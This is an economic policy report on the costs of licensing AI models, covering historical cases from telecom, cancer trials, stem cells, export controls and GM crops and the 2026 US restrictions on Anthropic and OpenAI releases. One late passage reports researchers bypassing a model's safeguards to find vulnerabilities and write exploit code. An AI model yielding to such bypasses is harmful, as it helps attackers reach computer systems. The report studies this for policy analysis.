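In 1981 the telephone company AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to offer voicemail as part of its ordinary service. The FCC refused because it feared that AT&T would subsidise voicemail from local phone charges. The court that broke up AT&T then barred its successors from offering voicemail, and they introduced it only in 1990, which Hausman estimated was five to seven years late. He used prices and subscriptions in 18 states to estimate that a 1% price rise reduced demand by 1.6%, and that voicemail was worth $1.27 billion a year to consumers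 by 1994.

Hausman's main estimate depends on the shape of the demand curve at prices that no company had charged. The data covered prices from $2.80 to $11 a month, but consumer surplus includes what the keenest customers would have paid above that. Hausman assumed that a few people would pay almost any price. When he used a straight-line demand curve instead, demand reached zero at about $13 a month and the estimate fell to $480 million. The economist Ariel Pakes, commenting on the paper, found the lower figure convincing but relied more on Hausman's rough calculations than on his statistical model.

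Mobile phone technology was ready in the early 1970s, but service didn't begin until 1983, largely because the FCC couldn't decide whether AT&T, its rivals or both should provide it. Hausman estimated that mobile phones were worth $49.8 billion a year to consumers by 1994, or $24.2 billion if demand is assumed to be linear. The higher figure leaves out any value above the price charged in 1985, because demand responded so weakly to price that his main demand curve implied an infinite consumer surplus.

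Valuing the delay requires another assumption, about what mobile phones would have been like without it. Hausman assumed that in 1983 they would have cost 50% more than in 1994 and demand would have been half as large, which gives a loss of $16.7 billion for that year. Greg Rosston, an FCC economist, replied that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 by 1991, so 50% may be far too low. He added that the FCC's plan in the mid-1970s was to give the airwaves to a single operator. By 1983 it had settled on two in each city, so the delay also brought some competition.

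Hausman chose two products that became very successful. His paper also mentions failures such as AT&T's Picturephone, and consumers lose almost nothing when a failure is delayed. The average loss per delayed product must therefore be smaller than the losses in his two examples.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, estimated that American telecommunications regulation cost consumers more than 60 times what the FCC spent on it in 2004. If AI licensing had a similar ratio, counting only the regulator's budget would make the probability needed to justify licensing about 60 times too low. But much of the consumer cost was higher prices, part of which went to the sellers. Three-quarters of the consumer cost came from how the government allocated radio frequencies, and a safety licence doesn't ration anything comparable.

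### Cancer trials that take too long to pay

Hausman could value voicemail because it was eventually introduced. To study treatments that were never introduced, *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) used differences in how long companies have to wait for results.

A company testing a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer, so trials take longest for the patients who survive longest. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, the company-funded one for advanced disease took three years and the government-funded one for early disease took 18 years. A US patent lasts 20 years from the application, so an 18-year trial leaves almost no time to sell the drug without competition.

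Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. Cancers with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. Companies might have been discouraged because trials take longer when patients live longer, but early-stage cancers might also have offered fewer promising ideas.

Leukaemia and other blood cancers help separate these explanations. Regulators often accept blood counts, instead of survival, as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so a trial can be short even if patients live for many years. Such a substitute measure is called a surrogate endpoint. Among blood cancers, research did not decline as survival rose.

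Budish and colleagues then asked what would have happened if survival from other cancers had improved as it did for blood cancers between 1973 and 2003. Five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In their data, raising five-year survival from 0 to 100% adds 8.1 years of life per patient, so the average patient would have gained 8.1 × 0.132, or 1.07 years. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that comes to 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from $7 billion to $172 billion.

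The estimate assumes that other cancers would have responded to extra research as well as blood cancers did. This has some support, because the two groups attracted similar amounts of research on cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time. But slow-growing blood cancers could be easier to treat than slow-growing tumours, in which case shorter trials would have saved fewer than 890,000 life-years. The gain would also be smaller if some researchers had moved to blood cancers from other cancers, because shortening every trial would not create more researchers.

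The approval system isn't responsible for the whole loss either, because even without a regulator, doctors would need years to learn whether a drug extends life. The figure is closer to the value of a quick test that works. Budish and colleagues say that it doesn't measure how far private incentives distort research, since everyone benefits from faster results. For AI, this suggests that quick, reliable safety tests could be worth much more than the money they save on testing.

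They also estimate that each extra year of waiting reduces research by 7–23%. The effect on AI could be greater because AI models go out of date quickly.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and meet other requirements. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, tested whether these obligations discourage firms from inventing things that would make them grow.

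Aghion and colleagues studied about 182,000 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with patents rose steadily with size, dipped just below 50 employees, then rose more slowly. Firms just below that threshold might have differed in some other way, so the researchers also examined how firms responded when their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Most firms patented more, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less.

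Only a small proportion of firms are that close to the line. To estimate the effect on the whole country, Aghion and colleagues treated the rules as a tax on the profits of every firm above it. Patents rose with firm size 0.949 times as fast above the line as below it. In their model this ratio equals (1 − tax rate)², which gives a tax of 2.6%. When they put this tax into a model of the French economy, it reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 5.4% reduction, with four-fifths of it due to less innovation per firm rather than to smaller or fewer firms.

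The national figure is based on the assumption that the rules caused the slower rise above 50 employees. The cause could instead be that large firms do more research that protects their existing products and leads to fewer patents. Aghion and colleagues found no similar change at 50 employees in Britain or the United States, which supports the assumption.

More seriously, the slowdown itself could be due to chance. The two slopes are 1.80 and 1.71, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.04, so the difference is not statistically significant. Other ways of estimating the tax give 1% to 5%. Since the loss in the model is roughly proportional to the tax, that implies 2% to 11% less innovation. The evidence that firms just below the line hold back is much stronger, but by itself it implies a far smaller national loss.

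### Growth theory and products that never arrive

Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, showed how large the losses from products that never arrive could be in principle. If the range of products is fixed, a tariff wastes a fraction of national income roughly equal to the square of the tariff rate, or about 1% for a 10% tariff. If the tariff also stops new products from arriving, the loss can be up to twice the tariff rate, or 20% of national income for the same 10% tariff.

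A firm deciding whether to introduce a product compares the fixed cost with what it expects to earn, and ignores what buyers would gain. Suppose a firm expects to earn $55 million from a product that costs $50 million to develop, and buyers would gain another $30 million. A $6 million licence makes the product unprofitable, so the firm drops it. Society loses the firm's $5 million and the buyers' $30 million, although nobody pays the $6 million. If the firm had expected to earn $70 million, it would have paid for the licence and buyers would have lost nothing.

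The large losses Romer finds therefore require many products that are barely profitable but very valuable to buyers. If most products earn far more than they cost, or if existing products do nearly the same job, the loss will be much smaller. His result shows that ordinary cost estimates can miss large losses, but we can't use it as an estimate for AI. The $50 million licence fee in the earlier example might exclude no developers, or one whose model would have been worth many billions to its users.

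### When a missing product is not a loss

Consumer surplus measures the benefit to buyers but excludes harm to anyone else. Suppose a new AI model would be worth $1 billion to its users but would help criminals steal $3 billion from other people. Blocking it would prevent a net loss of $2 billion, but Hausman's method would count the decision as a $1 billion loss. For a licence meant to prevent catastrophes, the omitted harm could be larger than the estimated loss.

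A missing product may also have been a near-copy of an existing one. A demand curve can account for this, because people won't pay much extra for a product that does what their old one does. A simple count of missing apps or drugs gives a near-copy the same weight as a major advance.

The people who would have made the product usually work on something else. If a licence stops a start-up from training a model, its engineers might build medical software with an existing model instead. The loss is then the difference in value between the two projects. None of these studies traced what the inventors did instead.

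Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that some regulations, such as environmental ones, encourage firms to innovate. The weak version of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that a rule leads to some inventions that firms wouldn't otherwise have made. The strong version is that those inventions are worth more than the rule costs.

The evidence Aghion and colleagues review is about labour law, so it is only indirectly relevant. One study found more innovation in American states that gave workers more protection against dismissal, which supports the modest form. Another study of the same laws found that productivity and employment fell, which counts against the ambitious form.

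The French rules also shifted innovation towards inventions that save labour, presumably because these let a firm grow without hiring a fiftieth employee. A licence based on training computation could similarly encourage developers to build more capable models with less computation. That innovation would be useful even if it also helped them avoid the licence.

### Why the average loss says little about breakthroughs

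A few products account for most of the value of innovation. By Hausman's main estimates, mobile phones were worth about 40 times as much as voicemail. Someone who studied only voicemail would have missed 97% of the combined loss from the two.

Suppose developers are planning 1,000 projects, of which 999 are worth $1 million each and one is worth $10 billion. A rule stops 5% of them at random. The average loss is 5% of the total value, or about $550 million, but the actual loss is never close to that. 19 times out of 20, the big project goes ahead and the loss is about $50 million. In the remaining case, the loss is just over $10 billion. A researcher studying a single country would probably see the small loss and conclude that the rule was cheap.

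Rules also stop some kinds of project more than others. Aghion and colleagues found that the French rules reduced only minor inventions, perhaps because firms that were going to cross the threshold anyway preferred to do so with a major invention. They cite a cross-country comparison that found the reverse, with stricter employment law reducing radical inventions but not minor ones. An AI licence could easily reduce radical inventions most, because a regulator would have the least experience of judging them.

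Forecasts don't help much in estimating the value of lost innovation. AT&T once predicted that the United States would have about a million mobile phone subscribers in 1999, but it already had 42 million by the end of 1996. If the company that invented the technology was wrong by that much, a regulator is unlikely to know which applications matter most. The most capable AI models may be both the most valuable and the most dangerous, so a study that misses rare breakthroughs could also miss rare disasters.

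### What an AI regulator would need to record

Good records make some of these effects measurable. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a study of Indiana, used records of when new services appeared and how long they waited for approval. It found that a lighter form of regulation tripled the rate of new services and nearly eliminated delays. Budish and colleagues needed a registry that had listed cancer trials since the 1970s, including which patients could join each one.

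An AI regulator should therefore start collecting data before its rule takes effect, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the earlier trend afterwards.

| What to record | What researchers could estimate |
|---|---|
| Training runs, product launches and start-up funding for several years before the rule | Whether activity fell below its earlier trend |
| Enquiries, unfinished applications and withdrawals, with the developer's reasons | How many projects developers gave up without a refusal |
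| The date of each application, question, reply and decision | How long approval took, and how much of the wait was the developer's own |
| Planned and actual computation, including for runs just below the threshold | How many developers shrank a model to avoid the rule |
| When the same model went on sale in other countries | How far the licence delayed access |
| Prices and user numbers for approved models and their closest substitutes | What a delayed model would have been worth to users |
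| Dangerous abilities found during review, and accidents after release | How much harm the delays and refusals prevented |

Developers below the threshold wouldn't normally report anything to the regulator, so the law would have to require them to file a short registration. Much of the data would be commercially sensitive. The regulator could keep it confidential at first and give independent researchers access after a year or two, when most of the models would be out of date.

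The regulator could also make its own effect easier to measure by reviewing similar applications in random order. Some developers would then wait longer than others for reasons unrelated to their models, and researchers could compare what happened to them. With only a handful of new frontier models a year, a clear answer would take a long time. The method would work better for updates to approved models, which would be much more common.

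Companies that were never founded don't appear in any register, so the best substitute is probably to ask investors and AI researchers every year which projects they turned down and why, starting before licensing begins. Some will blame the regulator for projects that would have failed anyway, but a sharp change in their answers after licensing began would still be informative.

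## Country comparisons: whether research and firms move abroad

A product that a licensing requirement keeps off the market in one country may still appear in another. Its inventors can move there, or people already there can build it first. People use "relocation" to mean either of these, or at least two other things, and each shows up in different data.

| What happens | Example | Data that would reveal it |
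|---|---|---|
| People move | A researcher leaves a laboratory in Boston for one in Singapore | Each researcher's employer and country, year by year |
| Firms move | A company closes its German laboratory and opens one in America | Openings, closures and jobs at each site |
| New investment goes elsewhere | A company keeps its old laboratory but builds the next one abroad | Locations of new laboratories, trials and data centres |
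| Foreign rivals grow faster | Nobody moves, but customers switch to a foreign supplier | Market shares before and after the rule, compared with a similar market that has no such rule |

Investment can go elsewhere, and foreign rivals can win customers, without anyone closing an office. Counting departures can therefore miss most of the effect.

### Stem cells: when Washington limited its funding

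In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for research on stocks of cells that already existed, but they could still create new ones with private or state money.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect. They counted the later American and foreign papers that cited 16 important early stem-cell papers. As a comparison, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 but that the policy didn't affect.

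After adjusting for the trend in RNA interference research, American stem-cell research fell by 59% relative to foreign research in 2002–03. The gap narrowed to 29% in 2004–07 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007.

The 59% may overstate how much American research was lost, because of the same double counting as in the GDPR estimates of venture deals. Before 2001, American and foreign scientists were publishing similar numbers of these papers. If 42 of every 100 American papers had then moved abroad, America would have published 58 papers for every 142 published elsewhere, or 59% fewer. If foreign output hadn't changed, the same 59% gap would mean that America had lost 59 of every 100 papers.

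American output had already dropped by about half in 2001. Papers in this field took six months to a year to appear, so a policy announced in August could hardly have caused that drop. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists held back after the 2000 election because they didn't know what the new president would decide. But the winner became clear only in December, which left little time for their hesitation to affect papers published in 2001, so something else may have contributed.

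Scientists at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but those at other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for instance, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Less famous universities would have found this much harder. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, probably because a scientist could work with a laboratory in Israel or Britain without emigrating.

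Little American stem-cell research moved abroad between 1999 and 2010, despite fears that much of it would. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, examined 1,847 stem-cell papers from those years. The American share was 34%, the same as in RNA interference. A steep early fall would barely affect this figure, because only 42 of the papers, about 2%, appeared in the first five years.

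Some of the research moved within the United States. After several states began funding it in 2005, publications grew quickly in those states and declined in states that did not fund it. Both studies counted papers by their authors' addresses, so they don't measure how many scientists emigrated.

Countries with stricter laws on embryonic stem cell research did much worse in that field. Germany, Japan and eight others, most of which banned at least some of this research, produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Public disapproval may explain part of the difference, since it could both discourage scientists and lead to strict laws.

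An AI licence would be more like these laws than like the American policy, because a developer that is refused a licence has no other regulator to apply to in that country, whereas a scientist who loses a federal grant can look for another funder. The American recovery is therefore a rather optimistic guide to what licensing would do.

### Satellites: buyers avoided American parts

In 1998, after two American companies allegedly helped China find out why its rockets had failed, Congress put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons. American makers' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 42% in 2002–06, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Many people blamed ITAR for the decline.

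Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, gives several reasons to doubt this. The American share was back up to 69% in 2013, while the rules still applied. The telecommunications industry, which buys many satellites, also crashed in the early 2000s. The satellite industry records revenue at launch, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered before 1996, when ITAR also applied.

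The late 1990s were also unusual because American companies were supplying large fleets of low-orbit communications satellites, work that soon ended. Between 1994–98 and 2002–06, the American share of all commercial communications satellites launched fell by 19 percentage points. It fell by only 10 points among geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and don't include those fleets.

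Surveys provide better evidence of how the rules affected companies, though the companies had an interest in looser rules. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 514 organisations reported at least one harm from export controls. Only 19 had moved production or research abroad, but 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors. According to Hoffner, 257 said foreign customers were avoiding American parts. European engineers, for example, redesigned a star tracker (an instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing) to use French components instead of American ones.

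Companies in the 2007 survey spent about $49 million a year directly on complying with export controls, and reported an indirect cost of about $588 million a year in foreign sales lost because of ITAR. They mostly blamed the lost sales on slow processing, and officials refused fewer than 1% of applications.

The lost sales were 12 times the compliance costs, but a company that loses a sale also avoids the expense of building the satellite. If its profit would have been 10% of the price, the industry lost about $59 million a year, slightly more than it spent on compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* says that the true loss to the whole economy is likewise usually a fraction of the lost sales. But the $59 million estimate leaves out any later sales that American companies lost to the new foreign competitors.

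### Encryption: other countries already had the knowledge

During the 1990s the United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, up from 656 about eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption, so the controls can't have done much to stop people abroad from getting it.

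The German company Brokat began by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market, although encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue. By withholding strong encryption, the United States had helped Brokat win customers for its other products.

But a count of products does not measure sales, and Hoffman and colleagues did not update their count of American products, whose number had probably grown too. A 1996 government study found that American software still dominated world markets. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey.

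Some foreign growth would have happened without US controls. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the earlier survey 16 years after the United States relaxed its controls and found developers all over the world making encryption products.

The largest estimate of the damage from encryption export controls, reported in McCullagh (1998), *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, was a forecast that they could cost the United States up to $96 billion over five years. Nobody could check the forecast, because the government simplified the rules for encryption exports in January 2000, less than two years later.

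### Genetically modified crops: investment left long before the company did

Anyone who wants to grow an experimental genetically modified (GM) crop outdoors in the European Union must notify the authorities. Notifications fell 79%, from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002 (European Commission, 2008). Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, attribute most of the fall to a de facto moratorium that began in 1999, when European governments stopped approving new GM crops for sale.

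In an EU survey, 61% of private-sector respondents had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years, compared with 39% of all respondents, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that about 22% gave legal uncertainty as their main reason. If that means 22% of all respondents, then more than half of those who had cancelled a project did so mainly because of legal uncertainty.

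In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. eFeedLink (2012) reported that the Limburgerhof site would shrink from 157 employees to 11. BASF still kept research in Europe, in Ghent and Berlin, according to Spudman's *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development* (2012). Field trials had reached their low point ten years earlier, so anyone who waited for a well-known company to leave would have noticed the problem a decade late.

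We can't tell how much of this the law caused. BASF complained that many Europeans did not accept GM crops, and farmers won't grow crops that shoppers refuse to buy. ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) reports that a BASF executive blamed both the "socio-political climate and the regulatory conditions". The campaign group Testbiotech (2024) found that applications for trials of conventional GM crops were still rare in 2023, long after the moratorium had ended.

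### Which rules drive work abroad

BASF could not have avoided the European rules by developing the same potatoes in North Carolina, because the rules applied to any GM crop grown in Europe. It gave up on products meant only for Europe and moved closer to farmers who would buy its other crops. A firm that wants to keep selling in the regulated market gains from moving only if

licence costs it would avoid > extra cost of working abroad + cost of moving

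In the earlier example, a model costs $1 billion to train and its licence costs another $250 million in fees, delay and risk of refusal. If training abroad is 10% more expensive and moving costs $50 million, leaving would cost the developer $150 million. If the licence covers only training inside the country, the developer would avoid the $250 million and save $100 million overall. If the licence covers every model sold in the country, the developer would spend the $150 million and still need the licence to sell there.

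Moving is therefore most attractive when a rule depends on where the work happens, the firm's staff and equipment can move cheaply, and another country is nearly as good a place to work. A firm with a new data centre at home would lose much of that investment by leaving, so it may stay but build the next one abroad.

Export controls still apply to a product after it leaves its country of origin, so they give foreign customers a reason to switch suppliers even if no firm moves. How many switch depends on what they can buy instead. Encryption was easy to replace, because programmers in many countries knew the mathematics and needed little equipment. Satellites were harder to replace, which may be one reason American makers regained their market share.

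### What could move in AI

Data centres are the hardest part of AI development to move, because they need huge buildings and power supplies. Computer chips are easy to transport but need a data centre to run in. But a developer doesn't have to move chips or data centres if it can rent computing power in another country for a single training run. It could then bring the finished model home as a file.

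Developers of the largest models may have nowhere equally good to move. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that no other country comes close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. This would do much less to keep developers of smaller models from moving. If training costs fall as quickly as *Certified Safe* projected, a developer could train a model with today's dangerous abilities almost anywhere within a few years, which would make a training licence much easier to avoid.

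Researchers can move more easily than data centres, although visas and families slow them down. The stem-cell scientists' experience suggests that many would first collaborate with colleagues abroad. An American AI researcher could advise a foreign laboratory over the internet, and this work would not appear in migration statistics.

A rule based on nationality could push some researchers abroad more directly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to the company's own foreign staff, as DW reported. Moving abroad would not have restored their access, but they had a new reason to prefer a foreign employer.

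Customers are probably the most mobile. A company that uses a model for simple tasks can switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code, but switching is more expensive for one that has built and tested a complicated product around a single model.

Anthropic temporarily disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans. The shutdown frustrated customers across the technology and cybersecurity industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against relying too much on certain models. The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and that it would probably happen again.

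These reactions don't show that customers left. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reported that the restrictions had sped up the rise of cheaper Chinese models. But in early June, before the order of June 12, Chinese models already held four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Sureka, who reports this ranking, adds that one of the Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, cost about a sixtieth as much as Anthropic's models, which could explain much of its popularity.

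The European Union's plan to rely less on foreign technology also came out before the order. A better test would compare each country's use of American models before and after June 12 with its use of other American software, which the order didn't affect.

Even customers who stay may prepare to leave. Leicht expects Chinese models to be an attractive back-up for some uses, especially when customers can download them, since a supplier can't withdraw a copy the customer already has. A company that keeps a back-up may send it almost no work at first, so usage figures would barely change. After a second shutdown, however, the company could switch within hours, whereas satellite buyers needed years to replace American parts.

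How long foreign customers will wait for American models also depends on how far ahead those models are. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated in January 2026 that China was about six months behind. If that is still roughly right, a licence that delayed American releases abroad by six months would let Chinese developers offer foreign customers models about as good as the newest American ones available to them.

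A government could avoid much of this by requiring a licence for every model sold at home, wherever it was trained, and leaving sales abroad to other governments. American developers would then gain little by moving and could still compete for foreign customers. But a model released only abroad could still be stolen or escape human control, and the harm would not be confined to other countries. Licensing training and foreign sales too would give the regulator more control over those dangers, but developers would have more reason to train elsewhere and foreign customers more reason to buy from someone else.

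## Direct observation: government gatekeeping over AI models in the United States and China

Most of the evidence about AI licensing comes from other industries, but two governments have begun to control the release of AI models themselves. In the summer of 2026 the US government held up new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. China has reviewed chatbots before their public launch since August 2023. These cases show how long particular American models were off the market and how many products passed China's review over a longer period.

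### From a voluntary order to export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that President Trump was due to sign an executive order on such models on May 21. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the same document. On June 2 he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

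The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners. The public might wait longer than 30 days, since the partners would get the model first.

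Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence. The clause does not ban licensing, because agencies keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered that foreign nationals not be allowed to use the models. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

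The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies on June 26. The general release followed on July 9.

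An official said in early August that the voluntary framework was final, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about the framework on September 1. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

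The White House has since moved towards audits. On September 29 it announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the policy of working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An audit doesn't give anyone the power to block a release, so this part of the policy is not licensing.

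### Is it licensing?

The administration denies that it licenses AI models. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

This seems to be literally true of GPT-5.6, since no known order prevented OpenAI from launching it, but it is much harder to defend for Anthropic's models. On June 30 the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export them, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So Anthropic had needed a licence until then, at least for foreign users, and in practice the requirement kept the models from Americans too.

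The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that Anthropic's case made the later request to OpenAI close to an order. Officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to pause its release, and they imposed export controls after that failed. OpenAI would have known this when its own request came. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was cooperating because this looked like the best route to a wide release. The two explanations are compatible, because a refusal might have led to export controls and a longer wait.

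The think tank criticizes the administration, but people with different priorities have reached the same conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government oversight of dangerous models but calls the June 12 action the worst version of licensing, because officials had no agreed threshold and acted after the model was on sale.

"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened to the two companies that summer. Whether it still applies depends on what officials would do to a developer that declined to join the framework. We can't tell, because nobody outside has read the framework document.

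### Days lost and users cut off

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export controls | Export controls | Request to the developer |
| Access beforehand | General, for three days | A small group, for three days | Limited previews |
| Access during the restriction | None | None, then some US organisations | About 20 companies at first |
| Length of the restriction | 19 days | 14 days for the first organisations | 13 days |

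The 13-day figure is unusually good evidence because we know roughly what would have happened without the delay. The Center for American Progress quotes a message in which Sam Altman said OpenAI had been planning an open launch on June 26. Researchers who study drug delays rarely have such direct evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

These delays are short. In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, a six-month wait cost about $100 million, whereas 13 days would cost about $7 million and 19 days about $10 million. But a 1% chance that the government would permanently withdraw the model also has an expected cost of $10 million. Investors might therefore care more about what the June 12 order implied for future models than about the days Anthropic lost.

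Users lose more if every release is late. At the growth rate assumed earlier for AI, delaying every release by 13 days reduces the benefit available at any time by about 1.4%, and delaying every release by 30 days reduces it by about 3.3%.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". This is probably the number who could have used it, and few of them will have built much around the model in three days. They also kept access to Anthropic's older models, so they lost the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model for 19 days. Withdrawing a model after a year on the market would do much more damage.

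Some of the burden outlasted the controls, so counting days would not measure all of it. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique that had worried officials. The filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### Who got early access

Both companies were market leaders, so these cases don't directly show how long a small developer would wait. But there are signs of unequal treatment elsewhere. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the framework by September, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

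This may not have hurt open developers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose code is not public, so open developers may face no review for now. But if the government later extended the framework to open models, these developers would know much less than their competitors about how to pass.

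The clearest inequality was among customers, since about 20 companies could build products with GPT-5.6 up to 13 days before anyone else. The records the government withheld include 28 messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, that name partners cleared for early access to a covered model. So the practice continued for at least ten weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6.

According to the government's index, the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House. A start-up that isn't yet an important customer of any AI developer would be unlikely to appear on one. If early access is valuable, licensing could entrench established firms in markets such as security software, even if competition among AI developers doesn't change. Nobody has measured this effect, and two weeks may be too short for it to matter much.

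### The security case

The government's main worry was hacking. Officials wanted to keep the models' abilities away from criminals and hostile states (Fortune, 2026). One official told Axios, in comments repeated by Transformer, that Fable 5 should be locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a coherent reason for a short delay, since the model may do less harm if defenders have time to prepare.

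A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed hardly any of the danger the report had described, and its efficacy (e in the formula for the justifying probability) was close to zero. But officials may have been more concerned about ways around the safeguards that nobody had found yet, and Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find a much broader one eventually. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in getting its model back, and the government hasn't published its own evidence.

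OpenAI raised a different objection, that restricting a model also keeps it from the people who defend computer systems. Giving selected defenders early access reduces this problem, but 20 companies are a tiny fraction of those that need to find and fix flaws.

### Separating the gate from the confusion around it

The delay to GPT-5.6 is the better guide to how long a gate by itself holds up a release, because OpenAI wasn't in a public fight with the government and sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while officials tested the model. Even so, some of the 13 days may have gone to improvising a procedure, because the framework didn't exist yet. A settled process could be quicker if the government tested the model while the developer was still doing its own tests. OpenAI had spent several weeks before June 26 looking for weaknesses in its safeguards.

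Unclear rules probably explain more of what happened to Anthropic. The company had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before the launch, but this did not protect it three days later. The two had not agreed on how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Under such a scale, officials might have set a deadline for a repair and left the model on sale.

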